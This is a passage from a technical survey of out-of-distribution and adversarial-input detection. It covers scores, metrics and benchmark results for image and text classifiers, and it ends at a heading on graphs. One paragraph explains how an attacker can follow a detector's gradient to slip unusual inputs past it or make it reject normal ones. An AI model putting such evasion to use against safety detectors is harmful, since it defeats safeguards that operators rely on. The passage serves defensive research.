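# Detecting out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs beyond image classification: text, graphs, molecules, object detection and control

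## What detection scores measure and what they assume

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning model is unlike the data the model learned from. An image classifier learns by adjusting its parameters until it labels most of its training pictures correctly, and it is accurate only on new pictures of the same general kind. Given anything else, it still has to choose one of the classes in its training set, and it often does so with high confidence. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that confidently classifies a picture of a crab as "clapping", although its training set contained nothing related to crabs. A detector is an extra component that scores how unusual each input is, so that the system can abstain, ask a person or fall back on a safer routine.

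A related line of research studies adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. The changes are usually too small for a person to notice. Both lines of work developed mainly around image classifiers. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering some forty detection methods, leaves to future work whether detectors designed for image classifiers also work on other problems and other kinds of data.

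### Unfamiliar inputs and altered inputs

Researchers usually treat training data as a sample from a probability distribution. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other are out-of-distribution (OOD). Zhang and colleagues noticed that even the field's founding papers did not define OOD exactly. They proposed that a distribution is OOD if practically all of its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has practically none. Their example is a picture of a car given to an animal classifier. The definition does not depend on classes, so it also covers models that predict a number. For a model that rates how positive a film review is, a sentence about something unrelated to films is OOD.

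This condition is too strict to check on real data. In practice, benchmark builders take one whole dataset as ID and collect others that share none of its classes, as *OpenOOD* (2022) describes. The choice of datasets matters because two datasets can differ in more than one way. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides input features into semantic features, which carry information about the label, and background features, which do not. Semantic shift is a change in semantic features, typically because a new class has appeared, as when a flight-booking assistant receives a request for meal vouchers. Background shift is a change of style, source or domain while the classes stay the same. For example, a model trained on film reviews might receive book reviews. Papers on images mostly call this "covariate shift", and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution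 Detection* (2025) lists changes of scenery and camera sensor among its examples.

Under semantic shift the model has no correct answer to give, but under background shift it does and may well give it. Arora and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, then tested it on Yelp reviews of local businesses. Its accuracy was 94.4%, slightly above the 93.8% it reached on film reviews. A detector that flagged every Yelp review as novel would have been right, but rejecting those reviews would have discarded many correct predictions. Predicting errors is therefore a separate problem from detecting novelty, and *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) posed them as two questions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "misclassification detection"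 or "failure detection" to mean finding wrong predictions on ID data only.

Benchmarks also grade OOD inputs by difficulty. Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, and far ones plainly do not. For a classifier of small photographs of animals and vehicles, photographs of other objects are near, while handwritten digits and close-ups of textures are far. In *OpenOOD*, near datasets have only semantic shift, while far datasets also have an obvious change of domain. The distinction is less clear for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, because its variety makes resemblance hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the OOD datasets for ImageNet by how well existing detectors did on them, so "near" there means little more than "hard for current methods".

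Adversarial examples have a definition of their own. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of the ground between the two problems, write it for a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ as

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne f(x).$$

Here $\delta$ is the alteration and $\varepsilon$ limits its size. With $p = \infty$, no single number in the input, such as a pixel value, may change by more than $\varepsilon$. With $p = 2$, the Euclidean length of the whole alteration may not exceed $\varepsilon$. The formula assumes that the input is made of numbers an attacker can change slightly, which suits pixels better than words or chemical bonds. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) classifies adversarial examples as covariate shift, alongside new styles and new domains. Unlike a new style, an adversarial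 alteration comes from someone who can study the model and the defence before choosing it.

### Post-hoc detection and its metrics

A post-hoc detector computes its score from a trained model without retraining it. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers train a model on ID data, freeze its parameters, feed it OOD data, and measure how well a score derived from the model separates OOD from ID data. According to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), post-hoc methods are attractive because they work with any model, preserve its accuracy on ID data, and suit large systems that would be costly or impossible to retrain. In operation, the detector compares the score with a threshold, which designers normally set from ID data alone because they cannot know in advance what OOD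 inputs will arrive.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates OOD from ID inputs across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a random ID input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare OOD inputs are, so a high value can mislead when they are rare. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector that catches 95% of them and flags 5% of ordinary inputs raises more than fifty false alarms for each true one.

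FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, evaluates a detection score at a single threshold. Its value depends on which inputs count as positive. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat ID inputs as positive, as do many papers on post-hoc scores. Their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold flags 95% of OOD inputs. Arora and colleagues use this second quantity but call it FAR95, for false alarm rate.

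The conventions can give very different values of FPR95. Suppose that 90% of OOD inputs score higher than every ID input, while the other 10% have scores distributed exactly like those of ID inputs. The AUROC is 0.95. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 95% of the overlapping OOD inputs, so FPR95 in the usual sense is 9.5%. To catch 95% of all OOD inputs, the detector must flag half of the overlapping ones, and therefore half of all ID inputs, so FPR95 in the reversed sense is 50%.

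### Scores from the classifier's output

A typical classifier works in three steps. An encoder turns the input $x$ into an embedding $h(x)$, a vector of internal activations. A final layer turns the embedding into one raw score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The oldest of the standard scores is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. The lower the probability of the predicted class, the more anomalous the input. With the sign chosen so that high values mark anomalies, the score is

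$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k.$$

These probabilities are poor guides if taken at face value. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The order of the probabilities is more useful than their size, because OOD inputs tend to get lower values than ID inputs even when both are high. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.95 against pictures of scenes. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results on language were uneven. The baseline separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. For a model that tags parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 against tweets and only 0.61 against weblogs, which are closer in style to the newspaper.

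What the maximum probability leaves out becomes visible on taking its logarithm:

$$\log \max_k p_k = z_{\max} - \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

Adding the same number to every logit raises both terms on the right equally and changes nothing on the left. The score therefore depends on the gaps between logits and is blind to their overall level. Liu and colleagues proposed using the level, in the form of the energy score:

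$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

Two inputs with logits (8, 4, 3) and (5, 1, 0) have the same maximum softmax probability, 0.976, because the gaps between their logits are identical. Their log-sum-exp, which is the energy with its sign reversed, is 8.02 for the first and 5.02 for the second, so the energy score ranks the second as more out-of-distribution. Liu and colleagues show a real example in which a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

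"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" interprets the energy as a stand-in for how probable the input is under the training distribution, and argues that training lowers it for ID inputs. But the usual training loss is computed from the softmax probabilities, which stay the same when all logits rise by the same amount, so the loss alone does not fix the overall logit level that the energy depends on. Trained networks tend to give familiar inputs larger logits, but this may not hold in a new setting. On CIFAR-10, switching from maximum probability to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, while the average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919.

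### Scores from the embedding

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, went back a step, from the logits to the embedding. They compute the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how widely embeddings scatter around their class mean in each direction. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

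$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c).$$

Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma$ measures distance relative to the training data's spread in each direction. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero and variances 9 and 0.25. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at a Euclidean distance of 3 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 9/9 = 1 and 9/0.25 = 36. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is common, and the second is six standard deviations away.

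The justification comes from a link between Gaussian clusters and softmax classifiers. If the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, the log-density of class $c$ is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12 h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h + \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} h - \tfrac12 \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c.$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns densities into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in $h$, which is the form of a softmax classifier's logits. The Mahalanobis distance keeps the first term, which grows as the embedding moves away from the origin in any direction and so helps detect inputs that fit no class.

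The link runs in one direction only. Gaussian clusters imply a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier does not imply Gaussian clusters, and Lee and colleagues wrote merely that the embeddings might follow that shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the embeddings of a trained classifier and found that a standard statistical test rejected normality for each class. Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. It scales every embedding to length one, $\bar h = h / \lVert h \rVert_2$, and takes the distance from the new input to the $k$-th nearest of the stored training embeddings:

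$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert \bar h(x) - \bar h_{(k)} \rVert_2.$$

With $k = 50$, this method had an average FPR95 of 29.2% on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis score. Scaling the embeddings matters, because distances between the raw embeddings of an ordinary classifier worked badly. The method's drawback is that the system must store the training embeddings and search them for every input.

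Three later methods adjust or combine these scores. ReAct (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) caps activations in the embedding before computing the logits, because OOD inputs often produce a few very large activations that inflate the model's confidence. ASH, from Djurisic and colleagues, removes most of an input's activations in a late layer, often as many as 90%, and rescales the rest or sets them to a constant. ViM, from Wang and colleagues, adds a logit for an imaginary extra class. This logit grows with the size of the part of the embedding that lies outside the directions in which training embeddings mainly vary. ViM ranks inputs in the same order as the scaled size of that part plus the energy score.

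Wang and colleagues also explain why no stage of the classifier is best for every purpose. Converting the embedding to logits discards any part of the embedding that doesn't affect the final layer's output, and the softmax then discards the overall level of the logits. Scores computed from the embedding alone avoid both losses, but most of them don't use the final layer's weights, which contain information about what distinguishes one class from another.

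The following AUROCs from Zhang and colleagues, rounded to two places, show how the methods compare on ordinary convolutional image classifiers.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near OOD | CIFAR-10, far OOD | ImageNet, near OOD | ImageNet, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
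| k-nearest-neighbour distance | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ReAct | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ViM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

No method is best on every benchmark. ASH comes last on CIFAR-10 and first on ImageNet, and the Mahalanobis distance falls nearly to chance on near OOD inputs for ImageNet. The ranking also depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues found that ReAct and ASH lose much of their advantage on transformers. On a harder benchmark, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), methods of the Mahalanobis family were the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every network, and methods that reshape activations or weights were the weakest. The lowest FPR95 among the 21 detectors on that benchmark was 64.4%. *TriScore* (2026) still uses every score in the table as a baseline except the plain Mahalanobis distance.

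*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that detectors meant to find new classes rely heavily on changes in style and image quality, which explains part of their success on far OOD inputs. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, redrawn and resampled pictures of known classes to the ID test data for ImageNet, the near OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points, because the detectors flagged many of those pictures as novel. Detection results therefore transfer poorly even between image datasets. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) points to large medical and industrial benchmarks on which post-hoc methods performed very differently than in the settings where they were developed. *SABRE* (2026) describes the belief that a detector's benchmark performance will hold in deployment as a recurring assumption.

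### One score for strange and for hostile inputs

Lee and colleagues introduced the idea that one detector could handle both OOD and adversarial inputs, whereas earlier work had mostly evaluated detectors on only one of the two. They reasoned that abnormal inputs of either kind should land far from the class clusters in at least some layer of the network, even if the final output looks confident. At several layers, they averaged the grid of activations over the image to get a single vector and computed a Mahalanobis score from it. They then added the scores, with a weight for each layer.

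With a network trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes, the combined score caught 90.9% of OOD pictures of scenes while accepting 95% of ID pictures. The previous best method caught 45.6%. For adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10, the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.958 against a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner, compared with 0.822 for the best earlier detector.

Both results depended on how the layer weights were chosen. Lee and colleagues fitted them on validation samples of the same kind the detector was meant to find, so the tuning used some information about the test. When they fitted the weights on a simple one-step attack instead, the 90.9% fell to 56.6%. The AUROC fell slightly, to 0.939, for the Carlini and Wagner attack, but dropped from 0.916 to 0.781 for the DeepFool attack.

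The attacks in these experiments targeted the classifier and ignored the detector, so a high AUROC against them is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Many attacks alter an input by following the gradient of the classifier's loss, the direction in which small changes to the input increase the error fastest. Karunanayake and colleagues explain that an attacker who knows the detector need only follow the gradient of the detection score instead, either to pass an OOD input off as normal or to make the detector reject normal inputs, which could put a system out of service. An attacker who wants a wrong prediction to go unnoticed has to make the classifier err while keeping the detection score low. Zhang and colleagues warn that adding a detector enlarges the part of a system open to attack, and that adversarial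 inputs can easily defeat existing detectors.

### What images supply and other data may not

The standard scores take several features of image classification for granted. Each is missing in at least one of the other fields.

- Class labels. The maximum probability and the energy need logits for a fixed set of classes, and the Mahalanobis score needs class means. Models of molecules often predict a number, such as a solubility or an energy, and many controllers output a continuous movement. Only a distance to the training data as a whole, or to the nearest training examples, carries over directly.
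- Independent inputs. Sun and colleagues state the usual assumption that training examples are separate draws from one distribution. In a social or citation network the examples are nodes that influence each other through their links, so one strange node can alter the embeddings of normal neighbours. Successive camera frames in a robot are nearly copies of one another.
- One vector per input. Image classifiers end in a single embedding. A language model produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), and a molecular model one for every atom. Somebody has to decide how to merge them, and an average can bury one odd word or one odd atom.
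- One prediction per input. An object detector draws many boxes on a single picture, each with its own label, and the picture may show ten familiar cars and one unfamiliar animal. It may also fail by drawing no box at all, which leaves nothing to score. A network that labels the nodes of a graph likewise gives many answers for one graph.
- Inputs that do not depend on the model's earlier outputs. A classifier's answer has no effect on the next photograph. A controller's action changes what its sensors record a moment later, and a text generator takes each word it has produced as part of its next input. A small error can thus carry the system step by step into unfamiliar territory.

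Of these settings, text classification is the closest to image classification, and control is the furthest from it. Text classifiers have classes and give one answer per document, and they lack only a natural single vector for each document.

There are four competing views on how to handle these differences. The first is that a plain distance between embeddings will separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones if the encoder has learned from sufficiently broad data. The second is that the score must use the data's structure, such as which nodes in a graph are linked. The third, more pessimistic view is that training discards information that detection needs, because a model keeps only what helps with its task. *MOOD* (2026) supports this view with results from 264 settings in materials property prediction, where every unsupervised post-hoc detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance.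 The fourth is that detectors should look for failure rather than unfamiliarity, since a robot may cope well in a strange room but drop a cup in a familiar kitchen.

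## The view that a good embedding is enough: text classifiers

Text classifiers provide the best evidence that distance scores carry over unchanged from images to other data. Most text classifiers start from a language model pretrained on a very large collection of text, usually by predicting missing words. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on labelled examples of one task. If pretraining has already produced embeddings that group texts by topic, style and source, a detector may need only the distance from a new text to the task's training texts.

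### From confidence to distance

Early work relied on the classifier's confidence. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, then gave them texts from five unrelated datasets. They measured confidence by the maximum softmax probability, which often detected the unrelated texts no better than chance in older models built on word vectors. To catch 95% of newsgroup posts, these models had to flag nearly every film review as well. The pretrained models BERT and RoBERTa always beat chance, though their detection was "still far from perfect". Hendrycks and colleagues thought that diverse pretraining data was part of the reason. The amount of data does not explain the improvement, because one set of the older word vectors was trained on 840 billion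 tokens and BERT on about 3 billion.

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, used distance instead of confidence to detect out-of-domain inputs. They tested this mainly on CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant that covers 150 intents and includes requests that fit none of them. On a fine-tuned RoBERTa, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.984 and an FPR95 of 7.3%, compared with 0.971 and 12.5% for the maximum softmax probability. The remaining errors were mostly mislabeled examples and requests close to a known intent. For example, the detector accepted "read my friend's text message" because the assistant had an intent for sending a text message.

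Podolskiy and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning consistently helps, because it packs each intent into a dense cluster. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) used no class labels and built its detector from Mahalanobis distances alone, but fine-tuning the model on texts from the task's domain still improved detection.

### Detection without fine-tuning

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) used the released RoBERTa model, which has about 125 million parameters, without fine-tuning it. They passed the ID training texts through the model and kept one embedding per text. From these embeddings they computed the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores with the formulas developed for images. The Mahalanobis score still needed class labels.

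For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa for ten epochs, or passes through the training data, in three ways. The first used the ordinary classification loss. The second continued pretraining on the ID texts before using the same loss. The third added a contrastive loss, which pulls texts of the same class together and pushes other texts away. They also ran an earlier contrastive method on some of the datasets.

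In most of the tests, the ID data was 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from twenty discussion groups that a classifier sorts by topic. The OOD data came from other collections. RTE and MNLI contain pairs of passages, and the task is to decide whether one follows from the other. Multi30K contains image captions, IMDB contains full-length film reviews, and NewsCategory contains short news items from HuffPost. The table gives the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score. The last column shows the best result among the fine-tuned models for each row.

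| ID data | OOD data | RoBERTa without fine-tuning | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 0% | 24.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups | MNLI | 0% | 15.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | NewsCategory | 0% | 21.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 0% | 1.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Multi30K | 0% | 0.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150, requests outside all intents | 0% | 0.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 1.2% | 14.4% |
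| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| NewsCategory, some classes | NewsCategory, other classes | 93.9% | 46.7% |

Whenever the OOD texts came from another dataset, the model without fine-tuning did better, often by a wide margin. The nearest-neighbour score gave the same 0% on six of the seven newsgroup pairs. Most of these figures come from single training runs, but Uppaal and colleagues repeated two pairs three times and got nearly the same averages.

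Repeated runs matter more when methods perform similarly. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, tested about 51,000 configurations of fine-tuned models and found that the random seed and when training stopped could change the results enough to make the ranking of earlier methods unclear. They gained about three points of AUROC by averaging the embeddings from all layers and replacing the Mahalanobis distance with a score that projects the embeddings onto many random directions and measures how close a new text falls to the middle of the training data. The last layer and the Mahalanobis distance are therefore not the best possible choice for a fine-tuned classifier.

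### What fine-tuning does to the embeddings

Uppaal and colleagues attribute their results to the shape of the clusters. Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa places all newsgroup posts in one tight cluster and each of the other datasets in its own cluster. The mean embeddings of the twenty topics are only about 1.5 degrees apart, while a typical post lies about 4 degrees from the mean of its topic. Because the topic means are so close together, the distance to the nearest one is nearly the same as the distance to the centre of the whole dataset, and anything from another source is far from all of them.

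A classifier, by contrast, needs its classes to be far apart. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the single cluster has split into twenty with wide gaps between them, and the topic means are about 90 degrees apart. Fine-tuning also moves an OOD text toward the classes it most resembles. The text doesn't quite fit any of them, so its embedding lands in a gap nearby, closer to the training data than it was before fine-tuning.

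The nearest-neighbour score provides some independent support. On the fine-tuned models, detection became worse once $k$ exceeded the number of training posts in a topic, roughly 400 to 600, because the $k$-th neighbour of an ordinary post then belongs to another cluster. Without fine-tuning, the posts do not form topic clusters, and performance stayed high at every $k$.

With RTE as the OOD data, FPR95 rose from 0% to between 18% and 24% after one epoch of fine-tuning, depending on the method, and to between 25% and 35% after ten. Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early, which barely reduces accuracy on film reviews. Between the first and tenth epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on IMDB, accuracy rose from 93.8% to 93.9%, while FPR95 against SST-2 rose from 25.4% to 61.8%. But early stopping does not restore the near-perfect detection the model had before fine-tuning.

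That model is a much less accurate classifier, however. When Uppaal and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a new final layer, accuracy on 20 Newsgroups was about 61% after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. A system that needs both classification and detection could run two copies of the encoder, a fine-tuned one to classify and an unchanged one to detect out-of-distribution inputs, but this would require extra computation for every text.

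### New classes from the same source

The last row of the table shows the opposite result. Uppaal and colleagues divided the classes of NewsCategory into an ID group and an OOD group, keeping near-duplicates such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" on the same side. All the texts came from one publisher, so only their subjects differed. Without fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.550 (barely above chance) for the Mahalanobis score and 0.816 for the nearest-neighbour score. Ordinary fine-tuning raised them to 0.877 and 0.925. Nearly all of the nearest-neighbour gain came in the first epoch.

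The cluster explanation predicts this. If pretraining groups texts mainly by source, new subjects from a known source fall inside the existing cluster. Fine-tuning spreads the known subjects apart, leaving gaps where new ones can be detected. This also resolves the apparent conflict with Podolskiy and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning helped. Their OOD requests were addressed to the same assistant as the ID requests and had the same style. CLINC150's out-of-scope requests are trivial to distinguish from newsgroup posts, with an FPR95 of 0%, but harder to distinguish from the assistant's ordinary requests, where the FPR95 was 7.3% even after fine-tuning.

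*ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026), a study of image encoders, suggests why the Mahalanobis score fell so much further than the nearest-neighbour score. Data from a narrow task may leave many directions of a general-purpose embedding almost unused, and the Mahalanobis distance magnifies small, irrelevant differences in those directions. In a direction with variance 0.0001, for example, a deviation of only 0.05 is five standard deviations, so it adds 25 to the squared distance. Discarding the low-variance directions improved on both the Euclidean and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons.

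If RoBERTa's embeddings behave the same way, the magnification would make detection worse when only the subject changes but could improve it when the source changes, because texts from another source may differ in the very directions in which the training texts vary little. In the test of IMDB against SST-2, the Mahalanobis score did have a lower FPR95 than the nearest-neighbour score, 0.4% compared with 21.0%.

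### Eight image scores on fine-tuned text classifiers

*Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) tests the more usual arrangement, in which the detector works on the fine-tuned classifier itself. The researchers applied eight post-hoc scores from image research to RoBERTa and trained each classifier five times. In the main experiment, the classifier sorted HuffPost headlines into seven classes. The table shows the AUROC of four of the scores.

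| OOD texts | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | ViM | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines from ten held-out classes | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Tweets | 0.748 | 0.848 | 0.892 | 0.929 |
| SST-2 film-review sentences | 0.842 | 0.926 | 0.960 | 0.964 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.953 | 0.986 | 0.929 | 0.995 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.966 | 0.996 | 0.906 | 0.998 |
| Texts in other languages | 0.951 | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.996 |
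| Random words from the known classes | 0.590 | 0.601 | 0.607 | 0.676 |

The nearest-neighbour score came first in every row, which supports the view that plain distance is enough. Two of the other four scores, KL-Matching and DICE, were worse than the maximum softmax probability throughout. ViM did well except on long reviews, and Baran and colleagues suspect that it performs poorly when a model trained on short texts is given long ones.

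New classes are easier to detect when they are further from the known ones. In a separate experiment, the classifier was trained on newsgroups from one of three broad themes (computers, politics or sport), and the other two themes served as OOD data. The nearest-neighbour AUROC was between 0.953 and 0.976, far above the 0.801 for held-out headlines.

For the last row of the table, Baran and colleagues replaced each headline with the same number of words drawn at random from headlines of its class, producing text that any reader would reject. The nearest-neighbour AUROC was only 0.676, lower than for real headlines on new subjects. When the random words came from the held-out classes instead, it was 0.887. The scores depended much more on which words occurred than on whether they formed a sentence. Baran and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still resembles a "bag of words" in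 this respect, an old technique that counts words and ignores their order.

### Novel meaning or a different dataset

The background shift between kinds of review was a particular problem for scores based on the classifier's output. For a classifier trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, Baran and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.760 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.749 for energy, against 0.975 for the nearest-neighbour score. The nearest-neighbour score did less well in the opposite direction, from Yelp to IMDB, where it reached 0.847.

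*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* derives the weakness of confidence scores from the division into semantic features $\phi_s$ and background features $\phi_b$. If the two are independent and the background does not depend on the class $y$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(\phi_b)\, p(y) \;\propto\; p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(y).$$

The factor $p(\phi_b)$ is the same for every class and cancels, so an ideal classifier's confidence cannot be used to detect a change of background. The probability of the text as a whole, $p(x)$, keeps that factor. Arora and colleagues estimated it with GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on the ID texts. Their score was perplexity, which measures how improbable the successive words are under the model. For SST-2 against Yelp, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.987 and the maximum softmax probability 0.575.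 For new classes of HuffPost news, the maximum softmax probability did better, with 0.789 against 0.602 for perplexity. Like perplexity, distances in a model without fine-tuning detect new sources well but new subjects within a source poorly.

Arora and colleagues also measured how well vocabulary alone separates two datasets. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on examples of both ID and OOD texts to tell them apart. Its AUROC was between 0.967 and 1.000 on the twelve pairs with background shift, and 0.720 on the held-out classes of HuffPost news. When two datasets differ so clearly in vocabulary, a high score is weak evidence that a detector recognises a new meaning. Near-perfect results are still an achievement for a real detector, which has no OOD examples to learn from.

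Differences in length may also make datasets easier to tell apart. In the benchmark by Baran and colleagues, HuffPost headlines average 10 words and IMDB reviews 231, so a detector that only counted words would separate most of them. SST-2 sentences, which average just under 10 words, were harder to detect than full reviews, although both are about films. In the tests by Uppaal and colleagues, RoBERTa perfectly separated newsgroup posts from all the other texts except IMDB reviews, which, like the posts, are long pieces by members of the public.

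The choice of pairs also makes the method look better than it is. Arora and colleagues left out inputs meant for a different task, because users generally know what a system is for. Most of the 0% results come from such inputs, such as passages from a reasoning test sent to a classifier of newsgroup posts. A company that sorts customer messages is more likely to receive a new kind of complaint in familiar wording, which is closer to the HuffPost test.

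A near-perfect detector can also reject many inputs that a classifier would label correctly, as with the Yelp reviews described earlier. At the threshold that accepts 95% of IMDB reviews, RoBERTa without fine-tuning rejects 99.6% of SST-2 sentences, but a classifier that Arora and colleagues trained on IMDB labelled 89.2% of such sentences correctly.

### Embeddings from current language models

Much larger models have since replaced RoBERTa, and their training data covers so much of the web that the boundary between ID and OOD has become blurry, according to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026). A detector can still define ID as the texts of one task, as Uppaal and colleagues did. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites experiments in which large language models detected OOD text well without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ID text could improve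 detection, and it generalised better when it kept the text-generation objective used in pretraining. The harm that Uppaal and colleagues found may therefore come from training a model to separate classes rather than from fine-tuning itself.

The Mahalanobis score remains in use. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies it to a filter that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, and other researchers have applied it to robot policies. *AP-OOD* (2026) still calls detection for models that generate text underexplored.

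Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, tested the idea with 33 kinds of embedding from BERT, older word vectors, three families of open models (LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral) and OpenAI's embedding service. In each of twelve tests, one or more classes counted as normal and the others as anomalies, and the detectors trained only on normal texts. The nearest-neighbour score had the best average, and neural-network detectors did no better than such simple methods. Its AUROC averaged 0.698 with BERT embeddings and 0.907 with the best embedding for each dataset. This supports the claim that better embeddings make elaborate scores unnecessary, although the 0.907 is optimistic because the best embeddings were chosen after seeing the results.

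Results varied widely across datasets. When the normal texts were encyclopedia entries of one type and the anomalies were entries of other types, the best nearest-neighbour AUROCs were between 0.975 and 0.999. For detecting "for sale" posts among the other newsgroups, the best was 0.746. For detecting negative film reviews among positive ones, the best was 0.734 and the average over all embeddings was only 0.568. The large models usually did better with the final token's vector than with the average over all tokens, whereas Uppaal and colleagues had found almost no difference in RoBERTa between the first token's vector and the average.

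In *TAD-Bench*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread with eight embedding models. The best AUROC was 0.964 for spam among ordinary emails, 0.642 for hate speech and 0.559 for offensive posts. Spam formed its own compact clusters, while the hateful and offensive texts were scattered among the normal ones, so no distance score could single them out.

Another experiment by Xiao and Fan suggests that a model can have the relevant information despite such failures. They gave a Mistral model 100 normal texts and prompted it to rate new texts for abnormality. On negative film reviews from IMDB, this gave an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.547 for nearest-neighbour distances between Mistral embeddings. On SST-2, the figures were 0.821 and 0.537. Mistral could distinguish positive from negative reviews when prompted, but the difference barely affected the distances between its embeddings.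 On the encyclopedia entries, the prompted model was close to chance, while the distances gave AUROCs between 0.850 and 0.999.

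## The view that the score must follow the data's structure: graphs

Text classifiers process each document separately, but the items in a citation network, a social network or a shop's purchase records are linked. Two papers that cite each other are probably about related subjects, so if one belongs to a field missing from the training data, the other may too. On the second view, a detection score for such data has to use the links as well as each item's embedding.

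### Nodes, neighbours and message passing

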